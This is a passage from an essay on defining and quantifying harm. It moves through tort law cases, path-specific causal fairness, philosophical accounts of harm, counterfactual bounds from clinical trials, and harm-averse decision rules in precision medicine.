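| Both | £20 | £10 |

The robber owes only £4 a week, because he shot a man who was already lame, and wrongdoers take their victims as they find them. If the driver owes nothing after the shooting, Baker bears £6 of his £10 weekly loss, although wrongdoers caused all of it.

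In a causal model made for this report, the accident takes £6, and the shooting takes whatever remains of the £10. The second loss is a mediator because the accident reduces it from £10 to £4. If we remove the accident and let the second loss grow to £10, the driver's total harm is 0. If we remove the accident but hold the second loss at £4, Baker would have earned £16, so the driver's harm is £6. The decision in *Baker* matches the second calculation. The model has the same structure as the example of the golf-club thieves, with the driver as Alice and the robber as Eve.

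Twelve years later, in *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981), the House of Lords chose the first. Mr Jobling had slipped at work in 1973 and hurt his back, which halved his earning capacity. In 1976 he developed an unrelated spinal disease that left him unable to work at all. The trial judge ignored the disease and awarded half of the lost earnings for the period after it disabled him, £6,825 out of £13,650. The Court of Appeal removed that sum, and the House of Lords agreed, because the disease would have ended his career anyway.

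The equations for the two cases are the same apart from the amounts. A robber caused the second loss in one case, and a disease did in the other.

### Whether it matters that the second cause was a person

The outcomes of *Baker* and *Jobling* fit a rule that sets aside the effects of other people's choices and counts natural events, but Lord Reid's reasoning in *Baker* doesn't support that rule. He relied on a 1913 case in which heart disease followed an accident at work, and he said that a month in bed with an unrelated illness would not reduce a plaintiff's damages. On that reasoning, Jobling should have won.

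In *Jobling*, Lord Wilberforce thought this theory of concurrent causes was unworkable as a general solution and unsupported by the 1913 case. The best alternative he could find was the "vicissitudes" argument. Courts already reduce awards for future earnings because illness might have cut a career short, so they should not ignore an illness that has actually occurred. But he saw that this is partly circular, since the reduction is fair only if an actual illness ought to count. He also doubted that courts could treat blameworthy and blameless events differently, because a judge would have to decide whether someone was at fault, probably without that person in court.

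Another criticism was that *Baker* had ignored possible compensation from the state. As a victim of crime, Baker could have applied to the Criminal Injuries Compensation Board, and a successful claim would have paid him twice for the same loss. Lord Wilberforce was also uneasy about the opposite result, in which a partly disabled man gets less because he has become more disabled. He concluded that no general, logical or universally fair rule could cover all these cases. He thought the result in *Baker* was probably just, but that courts should not apply its reasoning elsewhere. According to LawTeacher's *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, a summary updated in March 2026, *Jobling* is still good law, and *Baker* applies only when the later event is itself a tort.

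One reason for keeping that difference is that the gap Lord Pearson identified arises when two wrongdoers can each point to what the other did. Perry describes a 1927 American case, *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The court said that the defendant would owe nothing if the other fire had a natural origin, but would have to pay in full if a wrongdoer had set it. Perry thinks this is right because it would be unjust for one wrongdoer to escape liability by pointing to what another had done.

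This reason distinguishes wrongs from all other causes, rather than people from nature. If a driver had injured Baker's leg the second time through nobody's fault, a person would have caused the injury, but no second wrongdoer would have created the gap. Like the earlier argument for making Alice pay for the golf clubs, this reason also concerns only payment, so it can't show that a theft harms Bob when the backup is a thief but not when it is a flood.

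Criminal law limits liability for harm that results from another person's choice more strictly than tort law does. In *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, Simester (2017) imagines that D beats V unconscious and leaves him in a dangerous part of the city, where a member of a rival gang finds V and shoots him dead. Even though D foresaw the risk, criminal law generally does not count D as having killed V, because another person's free, deliberate and informed act came in between. D would typically be liable for the death in tort law.

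Simester argues that a conviction publicly labels a person a criminal, so nobody else should be able to bring it about by a free choice. The argument is weaker for an order to pay damages, which labels the defendant less. The facts and the causal path are the same in the criminal and civil cases, but counting the path has different consequences.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Researchers in causal fairness ask whether a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, 2017) proposes that a prediction is fair to someone if its distribution would be the same had her sex or race been different and her background factors unchanged. This definition counts the effects of sex or race along every causal path, while *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) counts only those along paths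 that someone has classified as unfair.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply to a college with two departments, physics and history.

| | Physics | History | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 44 of 100 |
| Women admitted | 35 of 70 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 44 of 100 |

Overall, men and women are admitted at the same rate. If sex affects admission only directly and through choice of department, and nothing else distorts the comparison, the total effect of sex is zero. But within each department, the admission rate is 10 percentage points lower for women than for men.

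To find the direct effect of being a woman, we keep the men's choice of departments and apply the women's admission rates, which gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%, 10 points below the men's 44%. To find the effect through department, we keep the men's admission rates and apply the women's choice of departments, which gives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%, 10 points above the men's 44%. Unlike in the robbery, the two effects add up to the total effect.

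Being a woman can also change individual chances even though the average effect is zero. Suppose that every woman who would have chosen physics as a man also chooses it as a woman. Then 20 of the 100 women would choose physics either way and 30 would choose history either way, and being a woman lowers each one's chance by 10 percentage points. The other 50 choose physics but would have chosen history as men, so their chance is 50% instead of 40%. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, being a woman therefore makes a difference for all 100, and it helps half of them. If only the direct path is unfair, Chiappa's approach implies that the college disadvantages all 100, including the 50 whose overall chance is higher because they are women.

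Equalizing one comparison can leave the other unequal. If the college raises its admission rates for women to match those for men in each department, the direct effect disappears, but the college admits 54% of women overall and only 44% of men. If it equalizes the overall rates instead, it can still treat women worse in both departments.

Real data can show the reverse pattern. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Most of the gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Whether this clears the university of discrimination depends on whether the path through department is fair.

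### Who decides which paths are unfair

Whether the path from sex to admission through department choice is fair can't be determined mathematically, and Chiappa's method takes that classification as an input. One person may think that applicants freely choose their departments. Another may point out that schools steer girls away from some subjects, or that a college chooses how many places to give the departments women prefer. A modeller could divide the path further, but someone would still have to judge whether each part is fair.

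United States employment law forbids employers from treating people differently because of sex or race, which corresponds roughly to the direct path. It can also forbid a neutral-looking requirement that excludes more members of one group, unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Legislators set this standard and courts apply it to each requirement, so a strength test may be lawful for firefighters but unlawful for clerks, even if it excludes the same share of women from both jobs.

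Political decisions can change how much an indirect path matters in practice. In April 2025 the US president issued an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against such indirect effects, known as disparate impact. The order did not repeal the underlying statute or change the causal facts about any employer's test.

A more basic objection is that the paths may not be separable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that many supposed effects of sex, such as the expectations that push women towards certain subjects, are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. If so, we can't work out how the college would treat a woman without any of them by changing one variable and leaving the rest of the model alone. The objection is weaker against a narrower question, such as whether an admissions officer would have decided differently if the same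 application had a man's name on it.

Bob's case does not raise this difficulty, since it is clear what it would mean for Alice to leave his clubs alone. But fairness research has an advantage over the harm cases, because a college can classify the paths before any applications arrive and then has to use the same classification for everyone, so it can't choose a path to suit its verdict on one person.

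## Philosophical accounts that do not select causal paths

Most philosophers who write about harm want a definition that does not require a list of fair and unfair paths. They test each candidate on cases of preemption, such as the two thieves, and cases of omission, such as Alice keeping golf clubs she might have given Bob. The counterfactual comparative account has trouble with both.

*The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three main views of what it is to suffer harm: being worse off than one would otherwise have been, being worse off than before, and simply being badly off. Each view is incomplete until someone specifies, respectively, the alternative, the earlier time, or what counts as badly off. So a definition of harm without causal paths may still leave a choice to whoever applies it.

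### Bradley's proposal to drop the concept

In a 2012 paper, Ben Bradley set demanding standards for a definition of harm. It should be compatible with any theory of well-being, cover harm done by cougars and earthquakes as well as by people, and not presuppose that harming is wrong. He thought the counterfactual comparative account was the best available, but that cases of omission and preemption refuted it.

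According to Hanna, Bradley grants that if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he probably would not and should not care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him. This gives some support to the view that the heart attack did him no harm on balance. Bradley thinks nobody can say the same about the basketball coach who chokes someone and would have done something worse without his anger-management classes, so he rests his case on that example instead. If the choking were beneficial, a man could turn his assaults into benefits by becoming more violent.

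One possible answer is that the choking harms the victim compared with leaving her alone and benefits her compared with a worse attack. Northcott defends an account of this kind, and a harm query has the same form because it always includes a default action. Bradley objects that harm would then lose its moral importance. Immerman illustrates the objection in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. On such an account, giving a needy person $100 is a harm compared with giving $200, and a gruesome murder is a benefit compared with a more gruesome one. This is a good reason not to call an act harmful just because *some* comparison makes it so, but it is a weaker objection to a doctor who has a reason to compare a drug with no drug.

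Bradley concludes that moral theory should stop using the concept of harm. We could still say that Alice took Bob's clubs without permission and that Eve would have taken them otherwise, but we would not go on to ask whether Alice harmed him. The same would apply to the clubs she kept. Hanna replies that Bradley may be asking too much of the concept. Some harms may be trivial, and we may need theories of rights and desert as well as a definition of harm to decide what to do.

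Dropping the word "harm" would not remove the need to choose a comparison either. A court that makes Alice pay for what Bob lost must still decide whether he lost a set of clubs or nothing.

### Hanna's two kinds of harm

Hanna defends the counterfactual comparative account by distinguishing two kinds of harm. An event is *pro tanto* harmful if it has some feature that counts towards harm, and *overall* harmful if its harms outweigh its benefits. Invasive surgery that saves a patient's life is only *pro tanto* harmful.

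Hanna starts from Bradley's list, which counts an event as pro tanto harmful if it is bad in itself for someone, brings about something bad for her, or prevents something good for her. Batman's heart attack prevents nothing good, since the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Hanna therefore also counts an event as pro tanto harmful if it belongs to a group of events that together do one of these things. The heart attack and the cannonball together deprive Batman of his future, so the heart attack is pro tanto harmful. It is harmful overall only if it hurt more than the cannonball would have.

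Hanna gives the same verdict when one person's act preempts another's. Alice's theft is therefore pro tanto harmful to Bob but not overall harmful, which matches a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of 0. This account replaces the choice of causal paths with a choice of which events to group together. If the group includes Eve's plan, the theft is part of a group that harms Bob. If the theft is considered alone, the loss of the clubs does not count even as a pro tanto harm. Hanna relies on Neil Feit's theory of plural harm to determine which events belong to the group, but does not defend the theory in detail.

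The coach case needs a different solution, because the coach preempts himself. For free acts, Hanna compares what happened with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that *type*, where the agent's fundamental intention determines the type. The coach meant to restrain himself, but he also meant to hurt his victim, and only the second intention explains both what he did and what he would have done otherwise. Without the intention to hurt her, he would have left her alone, so the choking was overall harmful. If he had so little control that choking her was the only way to stop himself from doing worse, Hanna accepts that the choking benefited her.

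Immerman replies with the case of a coach who chokes someone because he wants to hurt her. The coach also believes that being hit with a baseball bat improves people, so if he had not wanted to hurt her, he would have hit her with the bat, which would have been worse. By Hanna's test, the choking is therefore a benefit. Hanna's general answer is that when the actual and alternative acts have different aims, either a single, more complex intention lies behind both or the agent lacks control. Neither seems true of this coach, who acts freely and would have had an entirely different purpose in using the bat.

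### Omissions and people who never think of helping

As an earlier section explained, Hanna accepts that Batman slightly harms Robin by changing his mind about the golf clubs. But an account that counted every failure to help as a harm would be absurd, so Hanna argues that things that do not happen are not events. If Batman has $100 and does not give it to Robin, there is no event to assess.

In another paper titled *Harm*, Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2018) points out that this defence works only if Batman never thinks of giving Robin the money. If he considers it and decides against it, his decision is an event. The defence therefore implies that the less Batman thinks about other people, the less likely he is to harm them. Suppose the Joker accidentally drops a cape beside a pond, Robin trips over it and drowns, and Batman never thinks of helping. The defence implies that the Joker harmed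 Robin and that Batman did not.

Hanna has an answer for some decisions. If Batman decides not to give Robin the Batmobile, the closest world without that decision may be one where he never considered the idea, and Robin doesn't get the Batmobile there either. But the same reasoning would imply that Batman did not harm Robin if he noticed Robin drowning, thought about helping and decided not to, because in the closest world without that decision, he might not have thought about helping at all.

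De Villiers-Botha argues that the omission and preemption problems both arise because people judge harm using ideas about well-being that the counterfactual comparative account tries to do without. If this is right, the account only seems neutral, and the choice of comparison depends partly on a theory of what people need or can expect. Beckers and colleagues make such a choice explicit by including a default utility in their definition of harm.

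### Causing a bad state

Another family of accounts replaces "would have been better off" with causation. On the causal account, as Johansson and Risberg define it in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, to harm someone is to cause her to be in a bad state. This seems to suit preemption well, since the heart attack caused Batman's death whatever the cannonball would have done. They give three examples of what "bad state" can mean:

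- a state that is bad in itself;
- a state in which she is worse off than before;
- a state she would have been better off without.

Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin defend non-comparative versions, which use the first meaning. Pain and bodily damage are natural candidates for bad states. One attraction of this view is that a harm still counts as a harm when a benefit outweighs it. *What is the harm in harmful conception* recounts Shiffrin's story of a millionaire who drops blocks of gold from the sky as gifts and injures one of the people below. The man may be better off on balance, but we want to say that the gold also harmed him. On a non-comparative account, his injury is a bad state however much the gold is worth.

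This view correctly implies that Alice does not harm Bob by keeping golf clubs she never owed him, since she causes no bad state. But having no golf clubs isn't bad in itself, and most people live contentedly without them. The view therefore implies that Alice harms Bob by stealing his clubs only if he is upset about it, and that a thief who robs someone too rich to notice does no harm. We could add "having lost one's property" to the list of bad states, but this brings back a comparison with an earlier time and turns the dispute about harm into one about what belongs on the list.

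Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, grant that the causal account seems well equipped to deal with its rival's main problems, but they reject it. One difficulty appears in a case that Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, takes from Norcross and from Carlson and colleagues. Jill is jealous of Jack, a rising film star, and punches him. The punch disfigures him and ruins his career. She could easily have left him alone, but if she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead.

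On the third meaning of "bad state", Jack's disfigurement is a bad state only if he would have been better off without it. If he would have been dead without it, the disfigurement is not a bad state, and the causal account wrongly implies that Jill did not harm him, as did the account it was supposed to replace. The other two meanings avoid this mistake, but one requires a list of bad states and the other requires an earlier time for comparison.

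In *Well-Being Counterfactualist Accounts of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2021) argue more generally that knowing how well off someone would be with and without an event is not always enough to determine whether it harms her. Suppose a rescuer breaks both of a pedestrian's legs by roughly pushing her out of the path of a car. Suppose also that she and Jack end up equally badly off, and that both would otherwise have died, again equally badly off. Jack's two levels of well-being then match the pedestrian's, yet Jill seems to have harmed Jack, while the rescuer helped the pedestrian. Jill could also have left Jack in peace, and the two levels don't include how well off he would then have been.

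### Worse than nothing

Immerman uses that missing option as the baseline. On his account, you harm someone if and only if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing at all. If you leave her no worse off than that but could have made her better off, you have failed to benefit her.

This solves the cases in which an agent preempts himself. If Jill or the coach had done nothing, their victims would have been unhurt. It also avoids counting harmless acts as harms. Suppose someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have pleased her more. The counterfactual comparative account implies that the kind words harmed her, while Immerman's implies that they did not, because they left her better off than doing nothing would have.

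The account also yields the usual verdict that Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. The same is true if Batman gives the clubs to the Joker. This variant is awkward for anyone who says that keeping the clubs is harmless because it is not an event, since giving them to someone else clearly is one.

But on this account, there is no harm in the case of the two thieves. Immerman discusses a case with the same structure, in which two rival gangs order their members to kill a politician called Paul. The narrator kills him, knowing that a rival, Rivaille, would otherwise do it. Paul would still have died if the narrator had done nothing, so on this account the killing did not harm him. Immerman admits that this may seem wrong and offers three replies.

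The first is that rival accounts also fail to identify a harm here. This is true of the counterfactual comparative account, but accounts based on direct harm or actual causation both identify one.

The second compares the killer with a rescuer who pushes a pedestrian out of one car's path and into the path of another, which kills her. Immerman thinks the rescuer did not harm her, and that it is hard to see how the two cases could differ. Someone who separates harm from blame can agree that they do not differ but conclude that both the killer and the rescuer harmed their victims, and that only the killer deserves blame.

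The third reply is that we can assess several people's actions together. In another story, a killer drugs a witness and his partner then stabs her. Each spares her a more painful death at the hands of the other, but she would have lived if neither had acted, so their actions together harmed her. This works because both acted, whereas Rivaille killed nobody and Eve stole nothing, which leaves only the narrator's killing to assess in one case and Alice's theft in the other.

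Neglect is also a difficult case, because a man who adopts a dog and then ignores it seems to leave it no worse off than if he had done nothing. Immerman accepts that this is a failure to benefit and argues that such failures can be worse than many harms, especially when someone has taken on an obligation.

As a harm query, the account counts every path and always uses inaction as the default action. It leaves some freedom in how we divide what people do into separate actions. Suppose Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. Immerman says that the second action harmed Robin, but that the two actions together did not. Johansson and Risberg's objection from simultaneous actions, mentioned earlier, relies on a related weakness.

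### Comparing the options worth wanting

Thieme considers all the options available to the agent. In one of his examples, Arya has a painful disease and can take exactly one of three drugs. Drug A would cure her. Drug B would ease her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and drug C would be even worse. She knows none of this and takes B because it is blue. If she had not taken B, she would have taken C, which is also blue.

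On the counterfactual comparative account, taking B benefited her. Thieme, following Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, thinks this conflicts with two plausible principles. The first is that if an act benefits you overall, you have sufficient reason, as far as your own interests go, to do it. The second is that you do not have sufficient reason to choose a life not worth living when a good one is available.

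Thieme proposes asking whether each option leads to a life close enough to the best available to be worth wanting. An outcome passes if it resembles the best available outcome more than the worst, judged mainly by lifetime well-being but also by factors such as whether the person's life gets better or worse over time. This divides the options into an upper and a lower group. An act harms someone if it puts her in the lower group and benefits her if it puts her in the upper one. Drug A is the only option in Arya's upper group, so taking B harmed her. Jill's punch likewise harmed Jack, because leaving him alone was the only option in his upper group.

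If every option leaves the person equally well off, there are no groups and each act is neutral. Alice is in this situation because Bob loses his clubs whether or not she robs him. If she could also warn him, warning him would be the only option in the upper group, so robbing him and walking past without a word would both be harms. Immerman, by contrast, denies that an extra chance to help someone can turn a harmless act into a harm.

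The golf clubs example is a bigger problem for Thieme's account. Suppose Alice can give Bob her clubs or keep them, and he would be happier with them. Keeping them then falls in the lower group, so on this account it counts as harming him. Thieme set out to solve other problems, and the account does not solve the omission problem.

Options that nobody would take can also affect the verdict. The table uses invented values for Jack's lifetime well-being, and we judge similarity by those values alone.

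| Jill's options | Jack's lifetime well-being | Group with the first three options | Group if torture is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 100 | Upper | Upper |
| Punch him | 40 | Lower | Upper |
| Shoot him dead | 20 | Lower | Upper |
| Torture him for years | −100 | – | Lower |

With three options, the dividing line is halfway between 100 and 20, at 60. Adding torture lowers it to 0, so punching Jack now benefits him, as would shooting him. Eggleston found this kind of reversal strange in the case of the extra buttons. Thieme could reply that punching and torturing Jack are similar in that both make his life go downhill. But this similarity would have to outweigh a large difference in lifetime well-being, which Thieme considers the most important respect.

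Thieme accepts that "close enough to the best" is vague and that people may disagree about a distant second best. So someone using his account still has to decide which options were available and how to weigh the similarities between them, although they do not choose a default action.

### Worse off than before

In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends the causal account with the second meaning of "bad state". On this account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before, which resembles Perry's view of harm in tort law. Zhou's account is of pro tanto harm, so being worse off in one respect is enough.

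Like Perry's condition, it gives the usual verdict on both test cases without requiring a choice of default action, default utility or set of paths.

The account needs a way to tell what caused what. Zhou adopts no particular theory of causation and relies on causal judgments that are generally uncontroversial. This requires assuming that causation is more than simple counterfactual dependence, since otherwise Alice's theft would not have caused Bob's loss. Common sense is enough for the theft, but not for the case of the officer who watches a soldier drown while snipers wait. The soldier is worse off than before, so whether the officer harmed him depends on the disputed question of whether staying on the bank caused his death.

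Whether someone is worse off than before also depends on which earlier time we choose. When Batman takes back the clubs he has just given Robin, Robin is worse off than he was a minute earlier but no worse off than he was that morning. *What is the harm in harmful conception* reports a related complaint that comparative accounts count too many harms, because a person can be worse off than at many earlier moments without suffering a separate harm for each.

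A more serious problem concerns people whose situation would have changed without the event. Suppose a rescuer dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her away from a car that would have killed her. She was alive and uninjured before the rescue and is alive and injured after it, so compared with her earlier state, she has only lost. To count her survival as a benefit, we have to compare it with what would have happened without the rescue. This case challenges Zhou's view that it is easy to build an account of overall harm from one of pro tanto harm.

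Perry was troubled by the opposite problem, in which someone stops a patient from recovering. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the comparison with an earlier time but adds that being badly off is also a harm. A hybrid account can count the patient's continuing illness as a harm, but it needs both an earlier time for comparison and a standard for being badly off.

### When nothing settles what would have happened

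Preemption and omission are unusual cases, so a defender of counterfactual accounts can treat them as exceptions, and Wingårdh thinks that objections based on such cases have limited force. In his 2026 paper, he instead focuses on standard cases and argues that there is usually no truth about whether the victim would otherwise have been better off. If he is right, most ordinary harms do not count as harms on these accounts.

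This might happen in a mugging. Without it, the victim would probably have walked home with his wallet, but he might have reached the next crossing sooner and been hit by a bus. If nothing about the world settles which would have happened, it isn't true that he *would* have been better off without the mugging.

Wingårdh also applies the objection to accounts that compare the victim with how he would have been without some state of affairs that the event caused. The objection therefore covers the third version of the causal account. Immerman's account seems to need the same kind of fact, since it depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A comparison with the past does not need such a fact, because the victim did have his wallet an hour ago.

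One reply is that "probably better off" is good enough. A harm query can use probabilities, but the account must then either specify how likely a better outcome must be or measure harm as an average.

Pitcovski and Peet present the problem of chance as a dilemma. We can avoid the extreme indeterminacy described earlier only by adopting a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore atypical scenarios, such as the unlucky bus. But what actually happened may be atypical too. Suppose a woman sneezes just before a lottery draw that depends on chance, and she wins. If she hadn't sneezed, a fresh draw would typically have gone to someone else, so her sneeze seems to have made her rich.

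A structural causal model can avoid this result by treating the draw as a background factor and holding it at its actual value, so that she wins with or without the sneeze. But the modeller has to decide which chance events to hold fixed, and a similar choice about background factors reversed the answer in the eye clinic example.

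## Estimating harm and using it in decisions

The examples so far assumed that the causal model's equations were known, but a hospital rarely knows them. It usually has trial results, which cannot show how many patients die with a treatment but would have lived without it.

### What a trial leaves open

Suppose 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment. Each patient belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether she would survive with treatment and whether she would survive without it. Let h be the share who would die if treated but survive if untreated. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, h is the expected total harm.

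| | Lives if treated | Dies if treated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if untreated | 0.5 − h | h | 0.5 |
| Dies if untreated | 0.3 + h | 0.2 − h | 0.5 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The trial gives only the totals at the edges. Choosing h determines the other three shares, and the only requirement is that none of the four is negative. Since one of the other shares is 0.2 − h, h must be between 0 and 0.2. Every value in this range fits the trial equally well, and enrolling more patients would not narrow the range. The two treatments discussed earlier both produce these totals, with h = 0 for treatment 1 and h = 0.10 for treatment 2.

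If a share p₀ of people survive untreated and a share p₁ survive treated, the harm lies between max{0, p₀ − p₁} and min{p₀, 1 − p₁}. Dawid and Senn (2023) derive equivalent bounds in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* and show that the range shrinks to a single value only if everyone in one arm of the trial has the same outcome, which they call "a most unusual state of affairs".

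Recording more about the patients can narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose half of them carry a gene. Carriers survive 90% of the time untreated and 70% treated, while the others survive 10% of the time untreated and 90% treated. The overall survival rates are still 50% untreated and 80% treated. But the treatment must now kill between 20% and 30% of carriers and at most 10% of the others, so the overall harm is between 10% and 20%. This narrower range applies even to a patient who hasn't been tested for the gene. A doctor who can test patients can do better by treating only non-carriers, which raises overall survival to 90%.

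### Adding records of ordinary care

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) that records of patients who chose their own treatment can reveal things about individuals that a trial alone cannot. In one of their examples, 49% of men in a trial recover with a drug and 21% recover without it. By the formula above, the drug harms somewhere between 0% and 21% of men. Outside the trial, men decide for themselves, with these results:

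| | Recovered | Did not recover | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Declined it | 21% | 9% | 30% |

The trial shows that 49% of men would recover if they all took the drug. Men who choose the drug and recover already make up all of that 49%, so the men who decline it would never recover if they took it. The trial also shows that 21% would recover if no man took the drug. Men who decline it and recover already make up all of that 21%, so the men who choose it would never recover without it. The drug would therefore harm exactly the 21% of men who decline it and recover, and benefit exactly the 49% who choose it and recover.

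In the same example, women have identical trial results but different records, and the same reasoning shows that the drug harms none of them.

This works only if the people in the trial resemble those in the records, including in the share who would choose the drug. Dawid and Senn think this is very unlikely in practice. They cite TARGET, an arthritis trial whose two parts had nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two parts differed at the start, and results for those taking lumiracoxib differed between the parts. A trial and a set of hospital records would normally differ more than these two parts did.

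### What path-specific harm requires

Direct harm is harder to estimate because it has the same difficulty and also requires the survival rate in a mixed world, where the act changes but the mediator keeps the value it had under the actual act.

Suppose half of the patients on a drug also get extra nursing care. To find the drug's direct harm, we need to know what share of patients would survive without the drug if each got the care she would have received with it. A further trial withholds the drug from everyone and assigns care at random; 70% of patients survive with care and 30% without it. The natural estimate of that share is the average, 50%.

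This estimate assumes that whether a patient would get care while on the drug is unrelated to how she would fare off it. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption, because it connects what happens to one person under two acts that cannot both occur. Nurses could easily violate it by choosing the patients who most need help. If they chose perfectly, everyone who got care would survive because of it, and the other half would include all the patients who can survive without care. Survival in the mixed world would then be 50% + 30% = 80%. If they chose as badly as possible, survival would be 20%.

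Recording what the nurses look at, such as how frail each patient is, makes the assumption more plausible within each group. But no trial can test it directly, since no patient is both on and off the drug. Even if 50% is right, it is only an average, so with 80% surviving on the drug, the direct harm could still be anywhere from 0% to 20%, by the same calculation as before.

Assuming that the background factors are independent is not enough either when the choice of paths creates a recanting witness, such as pneumonia in the AZT example. A recanting witness, by the criterion of Avin and colleagues, is any variable, other than the act itself, that the act affects along a path we count and that then affects the outcome both along a path we count and along one we exclude.

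To see why experiments then cannot reveal even the average effect, suppose a drug affects whether a certain substance is in the patient's blood. The substance cures her disease but also causes a side effect that cancels the cure. Half of patients have the substance in their blood when they take the drug, and half have it when they do not. Two very different drugs fit these facts:

- One drug changes nobody's blood. The same half have the substance either way.
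- The other reverses everyone's. Those who would have had the substance lose it, and the rest gain it.

Every experiment on the drug, the substance or the side effect gives the same results for both drugs. To find the harm through the side effect alone, we ask how many patients would recover if the cure responded to their blood as it is with the drug, and the side effect responded to their blood as it would be without the drug. With the first drug, nobody would recover, because their blood is always the same with and without it. With the second, half of all patients would.

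The substance is the recanting witness, and it raises the same problem as in the first table. Experiments show how common the substance is with the drug and without it, but not how many people would have it in both cases. A recanting witness causes no difficulty when we know the equations, as in the robbery.

### Weighing harm against benefit

A trial does fix one thing about harm and benefit, which is the difference between them. In the first table the treatment saves 0.3 + h of patients and kills h, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 whatever h is. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues generalises this to any utility function and default action:

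expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of the act − expected utility of the default

The proof has two cases. If a patient is better off than she would have been under the default, her harm is zero and her benefit is the difference in utility. If she is worse off, her benefit is zero and her harm is the difference. In both cases, benefit minus harm equals her actual utility minus her utility under the default, and averaging over patients gives the theorem.

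It follows that someone who maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore propose choosing the act with the highest value of

expected utility − λ × expected harm

where λ, the harm aversion, says how much extra weight harm gets. By the theorem, this is the same as maximising benefit minus (1 + λ) times harm. With λ = 1, killing one patient cancels out saving two.

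The rule partly answers the earlier objection from *Quantifying Harm* that a hospital which treats nobody harms nobody. A hospital that only minimised harm would indeed prefer treating nobody to giving treatment 2, but the rule also counts survival:

| | Survival | Expected harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.8 − 0.10λ |

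If treatment 1 is unavailable, the hospital gives treatment 2 as long as 0.8 − 0.10λ is more than 0.5, which is true when λ is below 3. The objection is sound when λ is above 3. A hospital with λ = 4 would let 50 in 100 patients die of the disease rather than lose 20 to the drug, because 10 of those 20 would have lived without treatment.

These scores use the known harm of each treatment. When only trial data are available, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm, which guarantees that nobody exceeds the harm they are willing to accept. However, the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so the score is 0.8 − 0.2λ, and the hospital treats only if λ is below 1.5. At λ = 2 it would refuse both treatments, even though treatment 1 harms nobody and the actual harm of treatment 2 is acceptable at that weight.

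Richens and colleagues prove that scoring bad outcomes more severely, for example by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1, cannot always replace counterfactuals. They call an act strictly harmful if another act has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. Under mild conditions, any goal that depends only on acts, circumstances and actual outcomes will favour a strictly harmful act in some environment, even if the agent is retrained there. This is because two environments can have identical outcome rates but differ in who would have lived otherwise, and such a goal scores each act the same in both. Maximising expected utility minus λ times harm never selects a strictly harmful act if λ is positive. However, the theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad environments are, and using the rule requires knowing the causal model in each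 one.

### The dispute over precision medicine

Precision medicine tries to fit treatments to individual patients. According to *Quantifying Harm*, Mueller and Pearl interpret "first, do no harm" as a reason to give harm more weight than benefit. They don't state an exact rule, but seem to favour treating a patient if and only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm. When there are two possible outcomes and the default is not to treat, this is the same as Richens and colleagues' rule.

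Dawid and Senn defend the traditional rule, which has λ = 0, and call the alternative "dangerously misguided". They apply the alternative to the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, counting each harm three times (λ = 2). The benefit of 49% is less than 3 × 21% = 63%, so no man gets the drug, and 21% of them recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same point more generally: if policymakers give harm extra weight, more people will usually die. They say they are not promoting either approach, but most of the problems they list are with the counterfactual one. A patient almost never learns whether a treatment harmed her in the counterfactual sense, so nobody can check by observation whether a policy achieved its aim. When the data give only a range for the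 harm, analysts must also choose how cautious to be, and that choice can change which treatment they recommend.

The argument from the death rate will not persuade anyone who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, because they already accept that avoiding some killings may mean more deaths overall. Sarvet and Stensrud anticipate this reply and answer that we have no direct evidence that there is a fact about what would have happened to each patient. This objection is more serious, because without such facts the extra weight given to killing has nothing to apply to.

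The men's example is also less of a dilemma than it looks, because a doctor could ask each man whether he wants the drug. Men who want it recover 70% of the time with it and never without it, and these rates are reversed for men who don't want it. Following their wishes gives a 70% recovery rate and harms nobody, which is better than either policy in the dispute.

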